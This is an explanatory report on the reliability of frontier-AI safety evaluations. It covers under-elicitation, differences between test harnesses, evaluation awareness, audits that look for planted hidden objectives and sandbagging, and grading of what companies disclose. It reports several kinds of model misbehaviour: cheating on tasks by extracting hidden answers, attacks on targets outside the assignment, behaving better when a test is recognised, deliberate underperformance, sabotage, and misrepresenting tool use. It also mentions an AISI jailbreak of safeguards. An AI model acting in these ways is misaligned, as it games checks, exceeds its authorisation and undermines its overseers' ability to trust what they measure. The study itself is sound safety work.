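One comparison uses RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR created. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on four of the tasks. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's score for the previous model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 0.21, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model on the same four tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for the same model (0.30) was ten times the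 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models (0.03).

Some of that difference may not be due to elicitation. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. METR's higher score was also only about halfway to the expert's. Still, Anthropic's figures would have given readers a poor idea of what the older model could do.

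Meta's cybersecurity tests are a clearer case. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) included tasks in which a model had to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta's researchers tested models from several companies. All the models did badly, and the researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But the test gave each model an entire program and required a single answer, without any reasoning.

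Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, first repeated Meta's procedure, and this step alone would have confirmed Meta's results. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on one group of tasks, close to Meta's 0.05, and 0.16 on a harder group, the same as Meta's score.

They then let the model reason at length and gave it a human researcher's tools, including a debugger and a way to run Python code. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the first group of tasks rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Ten attempts with Meta's original prompt produced only 0.12, so most of the improvement came from the tools and longer reasoning. Adding one sentence that instructed a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

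Glazunov and Brand also found an error in the other direction, which inflated scores. Some of the harder tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on those tasks over 20 attempts from 0.76 to 0.55.

Meta's conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. The striking improvement also came from an OpenAI model, so this is not simply a case of a company making its own product look good. But Meta's scores were poor evidence for its conclusion, and anyone who reran the tests exactly as Meta described them would have missed the problem.

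In the remaining example, Google DeepMind revised one of its own scores. According to AI Lab Watch, it first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt by its model. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch considers the second figure the better measure because real users can also try repeatedly. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily.

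AI Lab Watch calls these examples cherry-picked and says there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak elicitation can have a large effect, but not how often it does. They also come from models that developers replaced long ago. Anthropic has admitted that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which makes it less likely that the examples were isolated cases.

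### One model, several defensible scores

Outside testers sometimes elicit weaker performance from a model than its developer does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped its oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as its own products do, and the model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI would have been less likely to look for such problems in the harness if the low score had been on a test of cyberattacks.

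ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since begun reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup and lets the model decide which notes to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, including reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

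Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

Both scores are accurate, but ARC Prize treats them as measuring different things. One compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including one of The Next Web's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness the improvement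 was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Testing for the worst a model could do requires the strongest setup a capable attacker might use, but tracking results over time requires a setup that stays the same from one report to the next. A scheduled report that gives only one score will serve one of these purposes badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws much the same distinction and calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

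A test's result can also depend on its budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. More tokens let a model work for longer. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated computer networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. In such cases the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends that testers say so.

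### Developers and outside testers in 2026

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

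METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting every case as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

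METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It nonetheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. METR based this conclusion, which was favourable to OpenAI, partly on its own measurements and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. If those scores were too low, METR's conclusion could be wrong. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

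The problem of cheating appears to have grown quickly. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. An outsider who reran the test without reading the transcripts could have confirmed the wrong figure.

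Cheating makes a capable model look more capable, so a developer that ignored it would overstate the danger. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure risks understating the danger. Readers need the results under more than one rule for scoring these attempts, as METR provided for Sol.

OpenAI also describes giving AISI, an outside tester, a set of malicious cyber requests for testing the safeguards on GPT-5.5. AISI used its own method of attack. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got prohibited content from the model across those requests, and built a custom harness to apply it automatically. Sending the requests unaltered would have tested the safeguards only against attackers who made no effort to get around them.

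Tests by OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. In AISI's test, a pre-release version of Astra made an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI ran its test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, switched off.

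The two results are consistent because the tasks were different. Astra may stop at the boundary in one kind of situation and cross it in another. It may also be better than Sol at completing a complicated attack, so Sol's lower score in AISI's test may be partly due to lack of skill. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's 0% would have too favourable a view of the model, and an outsider who reran OpenAI's test might well have got 0% too.

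### Errors that survive a rerun

Reruns are good at finding mistakes in how a developer carried out a test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists implementation errors, biased scoring and unexpected sensitivity to small prompt changes among the problems that reruns often reveal. A careful rerun might have exposed Anthropic's grading error on BenchCAD. A rerun can also reveal lucky results if the outsider runs the test enough times.

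To rerun a developer's test, outsiders need nearly the same model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. They can obtain all of these for a public benchmark, but developers often keep tests of dangerous capabilities secret and may not release the model to the public. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders usually save effort by repeating only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. They are less likely to recheck a score far below the threshold, although weak elicitation could explain it.

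Repeating a test exactly also repeats any fault in its design. Glazunov and Brand avoided this by first reproducing Meta's scores and then using their own tools to test the models. Because they could reproduce the scores, they knew that Meta had counted correctly and could attribute the low scores to the restrictive setup rather than a mistake in Meta's runs. Changing the setup then let them see what the models could do with more help.

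Rerunning a test does not show what score would be dangerous. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's Deep Research system scored 70% on a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and that OpenAI did not say what score would indicate a dangerous capability. An outsider who also got 70% would confirm the figure but still not know whether it was reassuring. Outsiders also cannot rerun tests that a developer ran but never mentioned.

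Developers and outside testers may also rely on the same doubtful assumption about the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that assessments of whether models are aligned are less reliable than developers claim, partly because the models probably recognise many of the tests. It says METR relies on similar claims of reliability in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, though with more uncertainty. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, an outsider who uses the same test is likely to see the same good behaviour.

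## Experiments on test validity and auditors' access

A safety test shows how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lead it to behave differently, much as Volkswagen's software changed cars' emissions when it detected a test. If a model recognised every test but behaved no differently, the results would still be valid.

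Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in a case it takes to be a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 4.75% of real conversations, nearly five times the rate seen in testing. If it recognised only 20% of tests, testers would see misbehaviour in 4% of them, which is close to the true rate. Readers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

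### Remarks about being tested

Many models reason in writing before they answer, so the simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often they mention a test in that reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, first noticed spontaneous remarks of this kind in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They appeared in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025). The rate depends heavily on the test. An Apollo study cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found such reasoning in up to a third of the same model's runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims.

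In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that a model remarked on being tested far more often late in an experimental training run than early in it. The share of alignment-test samples containing such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% between the two versions compared, although the run included no alignment exercises. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not begun to mention tests everywhere. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) places the run within the training of its o3 model, before any safety training, whereas Hobbhahn describes it as a run from a bigger model.

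The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues' summary of its system card. As Hobbhahn understands it, this increase came mostly from alignment training. If so, more than one kind of training can produce the effect.

In a simulation where models worked as research assistants inside an AI company, AISI measured how often they mentioned that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.5% when it did not, compared with 17.1% and 12.7% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. These counts include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not see its reasoning, so its zero is much less informative than a zero for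 a Claude model would have been.

If models always wrote down when they noticed they were being tested, a rate of 20.6% would not be very worrying. Even if the model had behaved perfectly in every case it recognised as a test, its rate of misbehaviour in the other cases would be only 1.26 times the measured rate. If it had recognised 80% of cases, that rate would be five times the measured one. When a model mentions being tested in 20% of samples, Hobbhahn is more concerned about the other 80%, since the model may have recognised some of those as tests without mentioning it.

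In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models recognise a test without saying so. They used six models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read prompts that introduced either a real user or an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt. They then checked whether this difference also separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

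The method distinguished tests from real conversations moderately well. AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The method scored above 0.7 on every model at that model's best layer, or stage of processing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs on the honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a remark about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a randomly chosen signal would give.

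A low rate of remarks about being tested is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues' evidence that the models did recognise the tests is suggestive but not conclusive. Picking the best of many layers makes the result look stronger than it is, and some layers did worse than chance. The signal may also partly reflect the style of benchmark questions. But it is probably related to recognition, because the models made more remarks about being tested when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal.

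### Telling tests from real conversations

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five short questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC, which measures how well these scores separated test transcripts from real ones, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

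Small choices of method can change these figures substantially. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the most effective ones for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. If awareness appears to rise from one scheduled report to the next, readers need to know whether the developer also changed its questions or transcripts.

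Li and colleagues treat how often a model recognizes a test when asked as an upper bound on how often it does so unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. They assume that the model answers honestly, but did not test this.

Souly and colleagues used a similar method to find out what makes a test recognisable. They collected real sessions of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. They then asked models to pick the simulation from a pair of transcripts. Most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the environment itself looked realistic.

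The models still recognised the tests when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research. In their reasoning, they often cited the unusually high stakes, which a more realistic environment would not change. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because models probably do not yet do such work in practice. If they did, they might be equally suspicious of real tasks, and the test would still fairly represent ordinary use.

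AISI found no sabotage by the four models it examined. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged every one they checked to be a false alarm. This is evidence in the models' favour, but it has limits. The Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work when asked, and Souly and colleagues warn that a model might misbehave only when confident it would not be caught.

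### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiments change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo and OpenAI found that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had lacked them. Hobbhahn says the change was statistically clear but only partial, possibly because deleting the visible remarks does not remove all of the model's awareness.

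Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening internal signals that it associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then made fewer remarks about being tested and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with the explanation that awareness of being tested had improved the model's behaviour, but sees open questions about causality. For example, weakening a signal for suspicious content could also make a model less wary of bad requests.

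A model that recognises a test does not always behave well in it. OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or overseen, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Metagaming increased during o3's capability training, but in many of the alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same. In one scenario, where a good score would supposedly block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% of samples at the end of that training to 54.5% in the released model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

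In a scenario about falsifying records, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or only stopped writing down its metagaming reasoning. A fall in stated awareness from one report to the next therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has improved.

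Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reported that the model showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison cases. It still answered almost every question correctly, so Apollo saw little sign of deliberate underperformance. The model may be honest about its abilities, or it may have performed well because it suspected a test of honesty, and readers who saw only the scores would not know about this doubt.

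Some outside evaluators now treat a model's high awareness of being tested as a reason to doubt or withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. METR raised a related concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

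### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can avoid many of the cues in artificial tests by reusing what people have already asked its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

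They compared real conversations, simulated conversations and conventional tests on three measures of awareness, using only GPT-5.2. SWE-Bench, in the table below, is a public set of software-engineering tasks.

| Measure of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
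| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

By every measure, the simulated conversations were close to real ones and far from the tests for scheming. Depending on the measure it chose, a developer could report that GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested in 27%, 62% or 100% of the scheming tests.

The method's predictions can also be checked against real rates. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, although the forecasts used an improvement they made to the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, compared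 with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they think engineers can fix.

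Other limits would be harder to remove. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data in this way.

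OpenAI used the same automated graders for the forecast and the later measurement, so the two figures can agree even if both are wrong. If a grader always misses a certain kind of deception, both figures will be too low, and they may match perfectly. To detect such an error, outsiders would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions themselves.

Simulation is harder when a model works with files and websites, since its actions depend on things outside the conversation. OpenAI built a simulator for coding work by its own staff and asked GPT-5.4 to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. When the simulator was basic, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, roughly what guessing would produce, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time and other aids. This is evidence that the improved simulation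 was realistic, at least to the model OpenAI used as a judge.

Developers hold the best data for such tests, but outsiders can run a weaker version with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. They are rough, but they would let an outsider compare models from different companies without using any of the developers' tests.

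The method could be more useful in scheduled reports than in a single system card. A developer could publish its forecasts when it releases a model and the measured rates in its next scheduled report. After several rounds, readers could judge from the record how far to trust the forecasts.

### Auditors and planted faults

Rerunning a test that the model can recognise repeats the test's flaw, so an outsider adds more by using a different test or by examining evidence that the developer's test does not use. Researchers measure how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who do not know what it is can find it.

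In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

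The result suggests that deeper access matters, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also does not separate the value of seeing the model's internals from the value of seeing its training data, which may contain direct traces of a planted objective. Anthropic has since released an open copy of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on which other researchers can test their methods.

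Automated auditors do less well on the original problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internals. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

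Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested access on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

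The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which requires no access to the audited model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped less, and one that tried to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often neglected useful tools or could not tell important evidence from noise.

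This is consistent with the result from Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams were human and could read the training data. It shows that access helps little when the auditor cannot use it well. The success rates also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but added much less on models trained on examples of it. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of planted behaviour a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

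Experiments like this measure how often an auditor misses a real fault, which readers of safety reports normally don't know. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour 64.5% of the time, even with ten guesses. But every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish models that sandbag, meaning they conceal an ability during a test, from sound models that don't. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt included a password. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and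 examining the models' internals. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

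An auditor testing for dangerous capabilities may not need proof that a model was sandbagging. If the auditor is allowed to train the model, they can better estimate what it can do, whether it was sandbagging or just out of practice with the format. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training now, but caution that sandbagging that arises on its own might be harder to remove than the kind they planted. They also could not estimate how often auditors would succeed in general, because they had only one team of auditors and few models.

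Auditors may also need access to the setting where a model is used. For a later blind experiment, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage, but they generally misbehaved only when the company used them internally. Even a fully independent auditor who tested such a model only as a customer would probably see nothing wrong, no matter how many tests they ran.

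## What published reports omitted or disclosed late

In the auditing experiments, the researchers knew which faults they had planted. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in the models that companies sell, but outsiders can grade what each company discloses and compare its reports with facts that came out later.

### Grading what companies disclose

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broad audit of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Most of it came from public documents such as system cards and safety policies, but the Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight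 to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
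| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | not included | F | F | D− |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to self-evaluation. It covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly the company describes its elicitation, and whether outsiders test the model or review the company's own tests. No company scored above a C+.

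These grades mostly measure disclosure rather than safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little safety work from one that does a lot but publishes little. Only the "current harms" area draws heavily on how models behave, using public safety benchmarks and records of known incidents.

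An audit of public documents also misses whatever the companies have not yet published. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, Anthropic had known for over a month that the biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms had been off, but it did not publish this until August. Before 3 June, a Claude model had also broken into another organisation's systems during a test, and Anthropic had not noticed. The experts gave Anthropic the highest grade for information sharing without knowing either fact, though it may well deserve to rank first.

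Small changes in the grades are hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but since the previous edition the Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. The Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a one-step change is larger than the usual disagreement between experts.

Some indicators have little to do with whether a company's reports are reliable. For example, companies get credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit its approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download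 and modify. The objection has some merit for indicators about monitoring users, but less for tests of dangerous capabilities. A company that releases open models cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, so it has more reason than most to test them before release.

The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a public radio item, is based on this finding from the AI Safety Index, so it is not separate evidence.

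Readers can check this finding more easily than the grades because it concerns the wording of published policies, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with most new versions of its policy. In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Continuing development would not break that statement, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

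Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks narrower questions in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The December 2025 edition includes CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which has a question about how the company acquires training data, with seven possible methods, such as crawling the web, licensing data and paying people to produce it. Anthropic's answer names five. Questions like this make it easier to see which facts a company has disclosed, but a full answer could describe either good or bad practice.

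### Results with and without safeguards

A company can publish many test results and still omit a kind that readers need. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. Testing beforehand measures what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, and testing afterward measures how well the safeguards work. They surveyed company reports and found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

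They illustrated the point with four models. They first asked each model weapons-relevant chemistry questions that were harmless enough that safety filters would not block them, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Correct answers about chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
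| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The knowledge results alone make o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, and the compliance results alone make it look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the two results together show that o1 knew more than Gemini and depended more on its safeguards to prevent misuse. If someone stole o1 or found a reliable way around its refusals, the consequences would probably be worse than for Gemini.

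Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute. They chose their limits for calling a model risky, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as illustrations. The models are now old, and the survey does not show what companies report today, but the argument does not depend on the particular models.

For eleven months, contractors used Anthropic models with the filters disabled, although Anthropic was relying on those filters as a safeguard elsewhere. Tests run with the filters on would have been of little use for judging the risk from those contractors. It would have been better to test with the filters off, although the models could still refuse some requests because of their training.

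### Whether companies kept to their schedules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy during the policy's first year. It found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and replaced the tasks its policy named for testing autonomy without first revising the policy. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

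The late evaluations do not justify such a large change on their own. They were three days late, about 3% of a three-month interval, which would justify a short grace period. The missing techniques are a better argument for the change, because a test that understates what a model can do is a poor guide however often a company repeats it. But Anthropic did not attribute those gaps to a lack of time. It says the extra three days improved the evaluations, but its review does not include scores from before and after the delay, so readers cannot tell how much the results changed.

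Testing at intervals protects against a dangerous capability only if a model cannot go from clearly safe to dangerous between tests. A safety margin is supposed to cover that period. If models improve steadily, testing half as often requires roughly twice the margin, unless something else, such as a large increase in training, prompts an earlier test. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests in the same update in which it admitted that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods.

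Anthropic could have kept the shorter interval for a small set of quick, fixed tests and done the thorough elicitation every six months. These tests would have understated the models' abilities, but a sudden jump in scores could have prompted a fuller evaluation. The choice between three months and six was therefore less stark than the review implied.

The record for Risk Reports is still short. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, near the end of the six months allowed. In between, it revised the underlying policy twice in April, once in May and again in July, when version 3.4 took effect. One completed interval is weak evidence of whether a company will meet its deadlines when the news is bad or its staff are busy.

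Dated commitments at least make delays visible. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety goals shows that on 5 May 2026 it postponed the first phase of a group of ambitious research projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved the resources to another safety goal.

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 and committed to updating it "periodically". OpenAI set no due date, so no update can be late, and readers cannot tell what a long gap between updates means.

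### What the August Risk Report disclosed

Anthropic's second Risk Report contained a good deal of unfavorable news about the company, and the disabled filters were probably the most serious item. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access to the affected platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks someone with such aims could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer, who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

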